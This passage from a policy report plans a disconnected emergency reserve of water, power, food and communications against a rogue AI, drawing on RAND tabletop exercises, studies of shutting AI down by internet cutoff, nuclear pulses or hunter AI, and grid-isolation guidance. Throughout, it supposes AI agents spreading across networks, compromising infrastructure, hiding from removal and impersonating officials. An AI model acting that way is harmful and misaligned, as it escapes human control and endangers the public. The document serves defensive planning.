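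In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down infected equipment and cut critical infrastructure off from attack, but they doubted that the government could do so. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to work quickly enough with the companies that owned them. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors to decide what to protect, although they wanted much more detail. They also could not say how their emergency orders would affect the economy and society. In two runs, they argued over whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since civilians might also destroy equipment needed for recovery.

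In the second turn of every run, the players concluded that much of the country's critical infrastructure was probably compromised and might be hard to recover. They wanted backup systems, including for finance, food and health care. Players in one run said the rogue agents would probably have compromised telecommunications too, so the government would need separate, trusted communications.

Smith and colleagues list three priorities from the runs: quick analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. For water, power and communications, resilience meant having backups that would still work during a large cyberattack. They also infer that equipment may need built-in physical shutdown switches and manual backups.

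The design of the exercise partly explains these results. RAND withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn, so players naturally wanted better ways to identify attackers. It then told them that the agents had spread through the world's digital systems, which made backups an obvious request. I find it more informative that experienced officials wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable plants but did not know which ones those were, because the scenario did not require that ignorance.

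The scenario also covered only about a week, so it ended before a reserve would have become important. No player had to decide what to do when the diesel ran out or a hospital used its last insulin. RAND plans to run the scenario again, possibly in a version where the government has already invested in protecting critical infrastructure. If players in that version ordered shutdowns more readily, that would be some evidence for Gruetzemacher's claim that resilience makes leaders more willing to act. Extending the scenario to three months would test a reserve more directly.

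### Three options for stopping a rogue AI everywhere

Players in one of RAND's exercises can ask for a way to counterattack even if none exists. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three possible ways: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue system. He considered only extreme cases, in which a rogue AI had spread or would soon spread worldwide and threatened human well-being and the survival of the US government, and only options that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach.

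*Electromagnetic pulse.* The pulse would damage electronics and power grids, but its strong effects would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres under each explosion. Reaching even a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 detonations. Buildings, perhaps especially those that house large data centres, would weaken the pulse, but it might badly damage electrical transmission and distribution. People might therefore lose their electricity while many of the computers running the AI survive.

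Vermeer says a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it hurt the AI's ability to achieve its objectives more than it hurt people's efforts to survive. The AI could recover using shielded robots or stored backups, while people would have lost the power and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear states might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. He concludes that the option may not be viable.

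Shutting down the internet without preparation would cause massive economic harm and disrupt industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic and military functions. It might also fail to stop the AI. The internet has many redundant connections, and the United States does not control most of them. Some measures, such as disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, would mainly remove conveniences that people depend on but a capable AI might not need. Physical disconnection would slow internet traffic and might cut off some regions entirely, but it would never end all global connectivity.

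Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and coordinate that work without the internet. Vermeer says the harm would depend on which functions people lost and for how long, but he doesn't estimate either.

*AI tools.* One type would copy itself across computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. The other, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would find and delete the rogue system. These tools would do less damage to infrastructure and seem more likely to work, but are highly speculative. Restrictions that kept a hunter under human control might also leave it too weak to defeat the rogue system. A reserve would need protection from these tools too, since a program designed to spread and consume computing power could disable a pump controller as easily as a rogue AI could.

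Vermeer finds none of the three reliable. He recommends planning and coordination before a crisis, and says the lack of good countermeasures makes prevention more important. His paper is less useful as a guide to what governments would try first, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. He thinks authorities who could identify specific targets would probably do better with those.

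His work and the exercise are not fully independent evidence. Vermeer co-wrote the report on Robot Insurgency, and Gruetzemacher, whose argument about shutdowns draws on this paper, was one of the report's peer reviewers. Their agreement that a global shutdown would be both harmful and difficult is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same conclusion.

If Vermeer is right about feasibility, a patchy shutdown is more likely than a clean worldwide one. Some regions might lose their connections while others kept them, and the AI might keep running somewhere, in which case a reserve would have to operate while the adversary was still active. Recovery time would also depend on what had stopped the power. A government can end a blackout it ordered by reversing the order, provided the equipment is intact. After a pulse, people would have to repair or replace damaged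 equipment, perhaps without the factories that normally supply it.

### Emergency shutdown and what follows it

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) discuss emergency shutdown more briefly. They consider it relatively straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres. If the AI has spread beyond them, copies might run on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker secretly controls. Finding these copies could be effectively impossible, and the researchers say it's unclear whether shutdown would then be technically feasible.

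For the harder case, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and pervasive cyberweapons. Vermeer's paper, published four months later, gives good reason to doubt that pulse weapons would work. Barnett and colleagues also propose circuit breakers on the stock market, power grid and supply chains, to keep a failure in one place from bringing down everything connected to it. A reserve would be needed less if these measures worked.

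They find no technological hurdle to monitoring or restricting AI computing in data centres, but give controls on consumer computers their lowest readiness grade, meaning that these lack even working prototypes. So the least disruptive controls are closest to being ready, but they work only if the authorities act before the AI spreads.

The same paper describes a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up", in which governments would first respond to an acute crisis and then monitor computing worldwide. They might shut off AI chips or allow only approved uses. The researchers hope to exempt consumer computers, but say that might not be possible if advanced models had already spread. The researchers think a separate plan to stop production of new AI chips could delay dangerous AI by decades.

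A reserve might therefore still be useful after power returned. A factory that relied on cloud software could have electricity and raw materials but be unable to operate because the government had restricted the computers that ran the software. Pumps and breakers generally use older chips, so a stoppage in the most advanced ones would affect them less, and a reserve would not need its own supply of cutting-edge processors.

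### Food after a loss of infrastructure

The most detailed numbers on long outages come from models of food production, although researchers built these models to study solar storms, nuclear explosions, pandemics and ordinary cyberattacks. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would change after severe worldwide damage to the electrical grid. It uses a generalised linear model, a statistical method that here relates crop yields to several factors at once. Modern farming relies on machinery, fertiliser and pesticides, which farmers could not replace if industry stopped.

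The researchers divided the aftermath into two phases. In the first, the year after the catastrophe, farmers use rationed stocks of fertiliser, pesticide and fuel, and yields fall by 15 to 37 per cent depending on the crop. In the second, the stocks are gone and yields fall by 35 to 48 per cent. Of the four crops, soybeans do best in the first phase. Yields could fall by up to 75 per cent in Europe, the Americas and parts of India, China and Indonesia, while most African countries lose less.

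These ranges describe differences between crops, not margins of error. *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021), the thesis behind the study, gives some sense of how sensitive the estimates are. It put the losses at 10 to 30 per cent in the first year and 34 to 43 per cent later. The later figures changed by only a few points between versions, and the first-year figures by somewhat more. Because the two versions are closely related, their similarity doesn't show that an independent method would give the same answer.

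The model assumes that somebody rations fuel and fertiliser sensibly for a year. This assumption is important for a reserve because, after an AI takeover attempt, governments might not be able to find the stocks, communicate with farmers or stop hoarding. Some areas would then reach the second phase within weeks, even while warehouses elsewhere were full.

A reserve that could supply rationed fertiliser every year would be valuable. If a crop lost 25 per cent of its normal yield in the first phase and 40 per cent in the second, keeping farms at the first-phase level would raise later harvests from 60 to 75 per cent of normal, a quarter more food. The reserve could produce less than the fertiliser industry normally does, but it would still have to supply farms across a whole region.

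A country can also lose food because its trading partners have less to sell. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) used a network model of trade in the same four crops to compare the loss of infrastructure with an abrupt reduction in sunlight, such as nuclear war might cause. In the model, most countries lost 25 to 50 per cent of their food imports after the loss of infrastructure, and many lost 50 to 100 per cent after the reduction in sunlight.

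For this comparison, the researchers gave the two catastrophes the same magnitude. This helps to isolate the effect of where the losses fall, since infrastructure loss reduces yields more evenly around the world. However, the 25 to 50 per cent figure follows from the severity they chose, and they did not predict how severe a real loss of infrastructure would be. The comparison covers only the effect of lower yields on trade. If ports, ships, fuel supplies and payment systems also failed, imports could fall much further.

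Combining the two models gives a rough idea of the shortage. If a country consumes 100 units of these crops a year, growing 60 and importing 40, a 40 per cent fall in its own harvest would leave 36 units. Losing 25 to 50 per cent of its imports would leave another 20 to 30, for a total of 56 to 66. This is only an illustration, because the models assume different severities. People could reduce the shortage by eating grain that they now feed to animals, but a country that already eats most of its grain directly could do little of this.

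Supplying food on that scale would require a national grain store, not just a hardened building. An emergency ration of 2,100 kilocalories a day is about 0.6 kilograms of grain, so replacing 40 per cent of it for 10 million people for a year would take about 876,000 tonnes. Jehn, interviewed in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?*, names larger stockpiles as one possible preparation. According to the article, building them could raise food prices and worsen hunger now. Other preparations it suggests are stronger grids, trade agreements settled in advance and emergency plans, such as Argentina's for a nuclear winter.

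No published model seems to estimate how food would move from farms and warehouses to homes in a country without electricity. This gap is serious because fuel pumps, refrigerators and card payments all need power, so distribution would fail long before harvests did, and cities could go hungry despite a good harvest. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) includes AI among the possible causes of an abrupt global shock to the food system, but no model of such a shock seems to start from a loss of control over AI.

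### How long and how deep an outage to plan for

The figures for duration range from three days to forever, because they answer different questions.

| Length of outage | What the figure describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Backup power or supplies that water utilities should consider | American Water Works Association resolution |
| 3 months | Time an isolated plant should be able to keep running | Australian planning target |
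| A few months | Point after which the worst food predictions become likely | Jehn's judgement, in Advanced Science News |
| About 1 year | Period in which farms can use rationed stocks | Assumption by Moersdorf and colleagues |
| Indefinite | Time for which governments might leave networks off | Gruetzemacher's argument |

None of these figures measures how long it would take to find and remove a rogue AI from the world's machines, and neither Vermeer nor Barnett and colleagues estimate it. No historical case provides an estimate either, because ordinary outages end without anyone having to search millions of computers for an adversary that may be hiding in them.

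Jehn's estimate is the most useful of these for planning. He says that restoring the power grid within a few months would avoid many of the worst outcomes, because factories could start making fertiliser and fuel again. He doesn't give an exact threshold, and there probably isn't one that holds everywhere. A two-month blackout starting in March could stop a northern farmer from planting maize in April. If it started in November, it might not affect any harvest, but it would leave people without electric heating in winter.

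On this evidence, a reserve should cover at least a year. Under existing guidance, operators should be able to run their own plants in isolation for three months, so a reserve that covered only those months would do little except help plants that were not ready. Stocks of fuel, chemicals and spare parts could cover most of the first year if governments rationed them well, but factories in the reserve would have to start producing before the stocks ran out and in time for the next planting season. If an AI might still be hiding in networks, the reserve would also have to keep operating after the power returned.

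The estimate of how much supply would be lost is weaker. A food reserve might have to replace roughly a third or more of normal harvests, and much more in some industrial farming regions. No comparable model of an AI emergency seems to exist for water, heat and medicine, so the safest assumption is that outside deliveries to an affected area stop completely. A neighbouring area might lose nothing. Many regional stores would suit such an uneven outage better than one national site, but each would have to be able to support its region alone.

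Most AI emergencies may be far smaller than this. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to happen regularly, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems. The plausible incidents he cites would cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, but all would fall well short of a national or global catastrophe. If he is right, a reserve built for a year-long blackout would rarely face one, but its equipment could be useful in a local outage every few months. Using it then would give the staff practice, but it would also use up stocks and bring in more deliveries and contractors, both of which might give an AI system a way to reach the reserve.

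## Engineering studies and field tests of power and communications

A reserve that has to last a year needs water works, power stations and links between them that keep working without any outside connection. Cyber defence agencies and engineers have worked out much of how to prepare plants for this.

### Preparing a plant to run alone

The most detailed instructions come from CI Fortify, which Australia began in October 2025 with its target of three months in isolation. The US agency CISA launched its own version in May 2026, which calls for safe isolated operation "for weeks to months", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. On 28 July 2026 the two countries and several partners published a joint technical guide, hosted by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The guide advises operators to plan for "an extended period" and gives no number of weeks or months, although iTnews' *ASD to critical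 infrastructure ops* reported that it sets the three-month target.

Heidi Hutchison, an assistant director-general at the Australian agency, told iTnews that the agency chose three months because that forces companies to plan properly. A company can manage without its billing system for a week or two and hardly notice, she said. She added that a conflict could last longer than three months. The target is therefore mainly meant to make companies prepare.

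The joint guide has six steps, which the town water utility from the start of this report could follow like this:

1. It lists the smallest set of equipment and networks that keeps water flowing. Pumps and chemical dosing belong on the list, and billing does not. Hutchison expects companies to find this hard, because a system that the pumps need may sit inside the office network.
2. It identifies its critical customers, such as a hospital or a military base, and sets a delivery target in gallons per day. (A power company would set one in megawatts.) CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, pointed out that a power company can choose to supply one customer before another, while water systems aren't designed to work that way.
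3. It groups its machines by how critical they are and how far it trusts them, so that a breach in one group does not spread to the rest.
4. It maps every connection to the vital equipment, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services, satellite and mobile links, and neighbouring utilities. For each one it records who owns it, what information passes along it and how long the plant could do without it.
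5. It builds the points at which it can cut those connections.
6. It writes a plan for cutting them in stages, and tests it.

The fifth step is the expensive one. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, a plant can isolate itself fully only if its network is physically separate, sharing no switches, routers or computers with any other. Many plants look separate but depend on office systems for logins, shared storage, backups or clock synchronisation. If staff disconnect the plant without replacing these services, it may stop by itself, or the operator may shut it down deliberately. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down 8,850 kilometres of American fuel pipeline in response to a breach of its office computers, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that the east coast had fuel shortages for a week.

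The joint guide illustrates its sixth step with a fictitious electricity transmission company. The company first blocks remote workers from the control network, then blocks remote access from its own premises, then cuts all links between control and office systems. Next it drops the less important links to other utilities, and finally it disconnects completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage and keeps a paper copy of the plan. Operators should test all vital systems together, because a test of one system may miss a dependency that runs through another.

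Some of this applies well to an AI takeover. CISA assumes that intruders are already inside and tells operators to expect unreliable telecommunications, internet and suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* adds remote monitoring and cloud tools to the list of likely losses. The stages apply less well because they suit a crisis that builds up over weeks, in which a company can give up convenience a little at a time. Hutchison calls full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience". Software agents that can probe thousands of plants at once might leave no time for the early stages, so a plant in a reserve would need to practise going straight to full isolation.

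The guide also makes an exception for operators with scattered sites, such as power networks, which may have to keep using a telephone company's lines. It tells them to treat the carrier as potentially hostile and to encrypt everything with a dedicated device. Encryption stops a hostile carrier from reading or altering the traffic, but the carrier can still cut it off.

Rebuilding a compromised plant is harder to plan for than isolating it. In 2012 the Shamoon malware wiped more than 35,000 hard drives at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which needed over two weeks to recover, according to testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019). Aramco was a single rich company that could draw on computer suppliers worldwide. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that in a crisis operators will compete for the same vendors, fuel,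 chemicals and repair teams. If every utility in a country had to rebuild at once, recovery would probably take longer than two weeks.

These measures are voluntary. The Australian agency has no enforcement powers, and Hutchison acknowledged that operators would face extra costs. CISA had begun its first pilot assessments of American operators when it launched the programme, but layoffs and forced relocations had badly depleted the regional offices that were to do the work.

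### Choosing what must not fail

CI Fortify starts from the service that a plant provides, whereas Idaho National Laboratory's Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) starts from the worst thing that an attacker could make the plant do. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) assumes that the attacker is already inside, holds every password, understands the equipment, and has the engineers and tools to use it. The team does not estimate how likely an attack is, which is helpful when planning for AI takeover because nobody has a sound way to estimate its likelihood.

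The method has four phases. In the first, the team lists events that would cripple the organisation, drops those that no one could cause through computers, and ranks the rest. In the second, it maps the systems behind each of the worst events to find places where one part relies on another without any check. In the third, it works out what an attacker would need to know and do. In the fourth, it changes the engineering or the process so that the attack can no longer cause the physical damage. Where this is impossible, the team uses its findings from the third phase to decide what to watch for.

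The ranking uses scores of 0, 1, 3 or 5 on criteria that the organisation chooses, such as the area affected, the length of the outage, how widely the targeted technology is deployed, and how confident staff would be in the system after repairing it. An attack on a cheap device in every home can therefore rank above damage to an expensive one in a single place. In an example with invented scores, a damaged transformer at one substation might score 1, 5, 1 and 1, for a total of 8. A worm that spreads between smart meters and disconnects customers, which is one of Freeman and colleagues' examples, might score 5, 3, 5 and 5, for a total of 18.

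Using identical equipment at every site in a reserve makes training easier and lets the sites share one store of spare parts. But Freeman and colleagues point out that if malicious code worked on a company's standard controller, the company might not have enough workers to replace every controller. A sensible compromise is to standardise the parts that run no software, such as valves, fuses and motors, and either buy several makes of controller or use none.

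Another limitation of the method is that the team may exclude anything the organisation does not control, such as water supply and other basic utilities. A power company could complete all four phases and still depend on a gas pipeline that belongs to someone else. The team is supposed to look for such chokepoints, but one company can't redesign another's pipeline, so a reserve would need somebody with authority over several companies.

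There is little public evidence that the method works. Idaho National Laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021) describes work with companies whose services are highly critical to national security, and such companies have good reason not to publish their weaknesses. R&D World's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering*, an awards entry, calls pilot studies with a large electric utility and a national security platform "transformationally effective" but gives no measurements. However, the reasoning behind the fourth phase doesn't depend on those pilots, because it is the same as the reasoning behind Steffenson's mechanical valve.

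### The analog study that Congress ordered

The United States has come close to commissioning the research that a disconnected reserve would need. In June 2016, after the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, a group of senators introduced the first bill for a study of low-tech controls for American energy systems. Congress enacted a version in December 2019 as section 5726 of the defence authorisation act. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources reported that the attack could have been worse, and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did.

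The Act required the Secretary of Energy, within 180 days, to set up a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories. Working with volunteer companies, the laboratories were to look for new kinds of vulnerability and evaluate ways to isolate the most critical control systems. The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, names "analog and nondigital control systems", controls built for a single purpose, and physical controls. The secretary had to report to Congress on how feasible each method was. When the Senate passed the bill, Utility Dive described it as a study of low-tech replacements for automated systems.

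Congress authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and its reports. By comparison, the Department of Energy told the Senate in 2017 that it had invested more than $210 million in cybersecurity research for energy systems since 2010. Its examples were digital, including a self-healing security framework for the grid and protection for cloud services.

The work done under the Act also dealt mostly with digital systems. Thirty-five organisations took part, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022). They produced a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, a model network design for electricity companies, 20 categories of weakness in control systems and, in June 2022, a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering. These can help a utility secure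 its computers, but none compares analog relays, manual switches and digital controllers by cost, reliability or staffing. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* describes the final report on the Act as "coming soon".

The missing feasibility findings may be in reports that only Congress has seen, because the Act exempts information that companies share under it from disclosure. The Act addresses the right question for designers of a reserve, but they can't use any findings until somebody publishes them.

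The Department of Energy has since given more attention to AI. Its *CESER Strategic Plan 2026-2030* keeps cyber-informed engineering and adds a programme to protect energy systems from AI-enabled attacks, partly by using AI to detect intrusions and keep equipment running through them. This may be the better investment against human hackers, but if people lost control of AI, those energy systems would contain AI that could not be trusted.

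### Restarting a dead grid

A power station needs electricity to start generating, because pumps have to move water and fuel, fans have to move air, and the generator's magnets need current. Normally the grid supplies this electricity. Starting without the grid is called a black start. First, a battery or small diesel engine starts a modest generator, often at a hydroelectric dam, where the water that drives it is already on site. That generator energises a line to a larger station, which then starts its own pumps and fans. The crew connects customers in blocks and, once several of these small grids are stable, joins them together.

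A generator slows each time a crew reconnects a block of customers. Under a common setting, it slows by 5 per cent between no load and full load, which is 3 hertz on a 60-hertz grid. If a 10-megawatt unit running alone picks up 2 megawatts of homes, its frequency dips and then partly recovers, settling about 0.6 hertz lower until the operator corrects it. Automatic devices on American grids typically begin to disconnect customers at around 59.5 hertz, so connecting too many homes at once can cut them all off again. Homes that have been without power for hours also draw more than usual, because their refrigerators and heaters all start together.

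People can do this work by hand if they can talk to one another, but they can't react fast enough to protect the equipment. When a tree falls on a line, a breaker has to open within a fraction of a second, and Freeman and colleagues note that manual operation cannot match the speed of some automated functions. A grid without computers therefore still needs automation, which protective relays can provide. In an older, electromechanical relay, current from the line turns a metal disc against a spring. The larger the current, the sooner the disc closes a contact that trips the breaker. The relay has no software, and a technician can test it by feeding in a known current and timing the disc.

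Modern digital relays can each replace a whole panel of these and record what happened, so utilities prefer them. They are also attractive to attackers. Freeman and colleagues describe an attack that disables the overcurrent protection and then operates other equipment wrongly until something breaks. The Australian Signals Directorate lists a similar real attack, the Triton malware of 2017, which targeted the systems that protect human life at a Saudi petrochemical plant.

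A utility could keep both old and digital relays and wire them so that either can open the breaker. An attacker who controlled the digital relay could still cause a blackout by opening the breaker, but could not stop the old relay from opening it during a fault. The transformer would survive, and the crew could restore power after disconnecting the digital relay. The drawbacks are more false trips in normal times and the need to calibrate the old relays.

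How long a restarted station can run depends on its fuel or water supply. A gas-fired station usually stores little fuel on site and relies on a pipeline with automated compressors, which may themselves need electricity. A coal yard holds weeks of fuel, and a dam's output varies with the season. Solar panels need no deliveries, but they feed the grid through inverters, which run on software and often send data to the manufacturer over the internet. Hydroelectric plants with hand-operated gates are probably the best starting point for a reserve, with diesel where there is no river.

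Someone must also have the authority to order all this. Under a 2015 law, the US Secretary of Energy may issue emergency orders to protect or restore critical electric infrastructure once the president declares a grid security emergency. Such an order would settle whose lines are restored first, but only if it could reach the substations.

According to Security Magazine, an expert committee urged the electricity industry to hold more regional exercises that simulate cyber and physical attacks as well as accidents and storms. A tabletop discussion can show who would call whom, but only a live test with a real line switched off can show whether the diesel generator starts, whether the relay settings suit a small grid, and whether the crew can manage when an attacker feeds false readings to their screens. A test for an AI emergency should also be run without mobile phones.

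### Spare transformers

Losing a few large transformers in the right places could leave a region without power long after crews had restarted its power stations. These transformers raise voltage for long-distance lines and lower it at the far end. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and most are built to order, with delivery commonly taking more than a year. A transformer has few parts that could be hacked, but its cooling controls and the device that adjusts its voltage may be digital, and it can overheat if its protection is disabled.

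A national stock of spares is therefore easy to justify, but what to store and who should own it are disputed. Suppose a region has 40 large transformers in eight designs, five of each, and wants to be able to replace any four. If only an identical unit will fit, the region needs four spares of every design, or 32 in total, because an attacker might target four of the same design. If one flexible design can replace any of the eight, it needs only four spares. Flexible units would run less efficiently and might not carry the full load, but this hardly matters in an emergency.

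It is harder to settle who should own the spares. Utilities know which ones fit their substations and can use them for ordinary breakdowns, which keeps the stock in working order. But in a general emergency, each utility would have reason to hold on to its own. A government could send spares wherever they were most needed, though it would be paying for machines that might sit idle for decades. The committee that Security Magazine covered wanted both public and private money spent on physical resources for the grid. The risk of an AI takeover attempt strengthens the case for public ownership, because many regions might lose equipment at once. It also strengthens the case for storing spares beside the substations that would need them, because moving a 200-tonne load takes special vehicles and route planning, and both may depend on networks that are down.

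### Radio, cable and couriers

Crews restarting a grid have to coordinate across hundreds of kilometres, but the telephone network may have failed, been switched off on purpose, or become untrustworthy. The links between power stations are a weak point even in normal times. *Securing Grid Communications Infrastructure* describes a significant security gap in North American grid communications outside the facilities covered by mandatory standards. No single replacement for the telephone network meets every need. The figures below are rough.

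| Method | Range | Capacity | Hidden digital parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency (HF) radio | Hundreds to thousands of kilometres | One voice channel, or a few thousand bits per second | Software inside modern sets; automatic tuning |
| Broadcast radio | Tens of kilometres on FM, hundreds on medium wave | One programme to any number of listeners, with no reply | Studio computers; internet or satellite feeds to the transmitter |
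| Dedicated cable | A few kilometres to hundreds, with amplifiers | Voice on copper; billions of bits per second on fibre | Switches and amplifiers, which the carrier may manage remotely |
| Couriers | As far as the fuel lasts | Anything they can carry, hours or days late | Phones, vehicle computers, memory sticks |

HF radio travels long distances because the upper atmosphere reflects its waves back to the ground. It is the natural choice for orders between regions because it doesn't depend on a company or cable between the two stations. Operating it takes skill, since the frequencies that work change between day and night, and a signal may skip over a listener 100 kilometres away while reaching one at 1,000 unless the operator aims it nearly straight up. Anyone can listen or transmit, including an AI system that imitates a governor's voice, so orders would have to be encrypted with a one-time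 pad and carry a separate code to authenticate the sender.

HF's low capacity keeps the pad to a manageable size. At 2,400 bits per second, a 2,000-character order takes about seven seconds to send. One such order a day for a year uses 730,000 characters of key, which fits on 365 printed pages. The link is too slow for software. A one-gigabyte file would take more than 38 days to send, whereas a courier might drive it over in four hours. But a memory stick can also carry malicious code, so a reserve might reasonably let couriers bring paper but not files.

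Cable makes most sense over short distances, such as between a control room and its pumps or between a dam and the nearest town. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests dedicated fibres or wavelengths, and advises operators not to rely on encryption built into the industrial equipment. A pair of copper wires with a battery telephone at each end is cruder, but it contains no computer and a soldier or an electrician can repair it.

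Broadcast radio can tell the public where to find water. One transmitter with its own generator can reach a million people who have battery or car radios. The weak points are usually the studio, where computers schedule the programmes, and the link from there to the mast, so a reserve station would need a microphone and a mixing desk at the transmitter. Listeners would also need a way to recognise genuine announcements, since a convincing false one could send a city's residents to an empty reservoir. Printed notices at fixed places would make such deception much harder, because people could compare them with what they hear.

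### Fuel for one million people's water

The second step of CI Fortify is to set a delivery target. For example, the reserve for a city of one million people might have to supply only enough water for drinking, cooking and basic washing for 90 days, using diesel generators.

- At 15 litres per person per day, the city needs 15,000 cubic metres a day.
- At 0.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre for treatment and pumping, that takes 7,500 kilowatt-hours, or 7.5 megawatt-hours, a day.
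- Over 90 days it comes to 675 megawatt-hours. At 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, the city needs about 182,000 litres, or roughly 180,000.

That is less than a fifth of a litre per person and would fit in about six road tankers. A single generator could supply the average load of 313 kilowatts, although at least one spare would be advisable. Running for a full year, the suggested planning period based on the food models, would take about 740,000 litres.

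Fifteen litres of water per person per day is a common minimum in humanitarian relief. Americans typically use about 300 litres a day at home, so people would find this ration very hard. Supplying 300 litres would take twenty times as much fuel, about 3.6 million litres.

The energy needed per cubic metre depends on the terrain and the water source. Lifting a cubic metre of water by 100 metres takes 0.27 kilowatt-hours with a perfect pump, and about 0.42 with pumps and motors that are 65 per cent efficient. Half a kilowatt-hour is therefore reasonable for a city that draws on a river and pumps to modest heights. A city that desalinates seawater might need 3.5 kilowatt-hours, and therefore seven times as much fuel.

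Diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy per litre, so a generator that burns 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour converts 37 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity. A good generator of this size reaches that efficiency when well loaded. One running far below capacity might burn 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, which would raise the total to 270,000 litres.

The calculation leaves out leakage, which matters more than any of these. Pipes leak as long as they are under pressure, however little water people draw. If leaks normally take 60 litres per person per day, the works must pump 75 litres to deliver 15, and the fuel needed rises to about 910,000 litres. The city could instead shut the pipes and deliver water by lorry, which would take 1,500 trips a day at 10 cubic metres a load. If each trip covers 20 kilometres and burns 8 litres, the lorries use 12,000 litres a day, or nearly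 1.1 million over the 90 days, about six times what the pumps would need without leaks. The city may use the least fuel by keeping pressure in a few large mains and having people walk to taps along them.

It leaves out treatment chemicals as well. A chlorine dose of 2 milligrams per litre uses 30 kilograms a day, or 2.7 tonnes in all, which is easy to store beforehand but very hard to improvise. It also omits sewage pumping, firefighting, the crews' food and transport, and all other uses of power. One hospital with an average load of 1 megawatt would use 24 megawatt-hours a day, more than three times the energy needed to supply the whole city's water ration.

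A reserve of this kind could not come close to heating a city. If the city has 400,000 homes and each needs an average of 1 kilowatt in winter, the load is 400 megawatts, nearly 1,300 times that of the water supply. Supplying that for ninety days with diesel generators would take over 230 million litres of fuel. A city in a cold climate would have to keep people warm with wood, insulation or shared heated halls, or get its large power stations running again before people died of cold.

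## Supply-chain studies of fabrication and medicine

A store of diesel would not keep a city's water running for long without spare parts. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, puts the life of a standby generator at 10,000 to 30,000 hours of use, so one running continuously would wear out in 1.1 to 3.4 years. Pumps also wear out, and hospitals use up medicines that no ordinary workshop can make. To keep working after its stocks run out, a reserve has to produce some of these things itself.

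### Tracing every input

Planners can find out what a reserve lacks by starting from one product that people need and listing everything that goes into making it. If the reserve stores enough of an input, they don't need to trace it further. If the reserve can make the input, they list what that takes and check each of those items the same way. Otherwise the input is missing, and they have to buy it, learn to make it, or redesign the product to do without it. How much is enough depends on the area served, since 20 bearings might last one town for years but a whole region only a week.

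The more inputs a product needs, the more likely its production is to stop. If each input has a 1 per cent chance of being unavailable, and the chances are independent, production has about a 10 per cent chance of stopping with 10 inputs and about 40 per cent with 50. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) reaches a similar result for whole economies, with the expected loss of output rising in proportion to the number of inputs in the supply chain, other things equal. The paper quotes the economist Lawrence Summers on why prices are a poor guide to an input's importance. He said that losing 80 per cent of electricity would leave hardly any economy, but imagined economists reasoning that it could not reduce output by more than about 3 per cent because electricity is only 4 per cent of the economy.

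In the same model, loops in the supply network can amplify a disruption. For example, power stations need steel, and steelworks need power. A loop shows up in a trace when the same item appears twice. The reserve then has to store at least one of the items in the loop, or it can't start making any of them.

Tracing a supply chain shows where a disruption could spread, but not whether it will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about linked infrastructure, where alternative suppliers and fallback procedures can contain a failure. In normal times they usually do. *Drug Supply Shortages* (Lyons, 2026) describes research on US reports of drug supply disruptions from 2017 to 2021. Only 13.7 per cent of them led to a shortage, defined as a fall of at least a third in purchases within six months. The rate for similar drugs with no reported disruption was 4.1 per cent. In an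 AI emergency, the alternative suppliers might be cut off too.

No one seems to have published a trace for a disconnected reserve, so the figures in any example are rough engineering estimates.

### A replacement pump shaft

Suppose the shaft of a town's main water pump has worn out. The shaft is a stainless steel rod, 50 millimetres thick and 60 centimetres long, that carries the impeller, the spinning part that pushes the water.

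The workshop first needs a drawing. If the manufacturer never supplied one, a machinist can measure the old shaft, but the worn places, which matter most, are no longer their original size. It is much easier to measure the pump while it is new and file the drawing on paper.

The metal is a bar weighing about 12 kilograms. A scrapyard could supply one, but without the mill's certificate the workshop may not be able to identify the grade of stainless steel, and the wrong grade could corrode or crack. Steel bars keep for decades, so they are easy to store.

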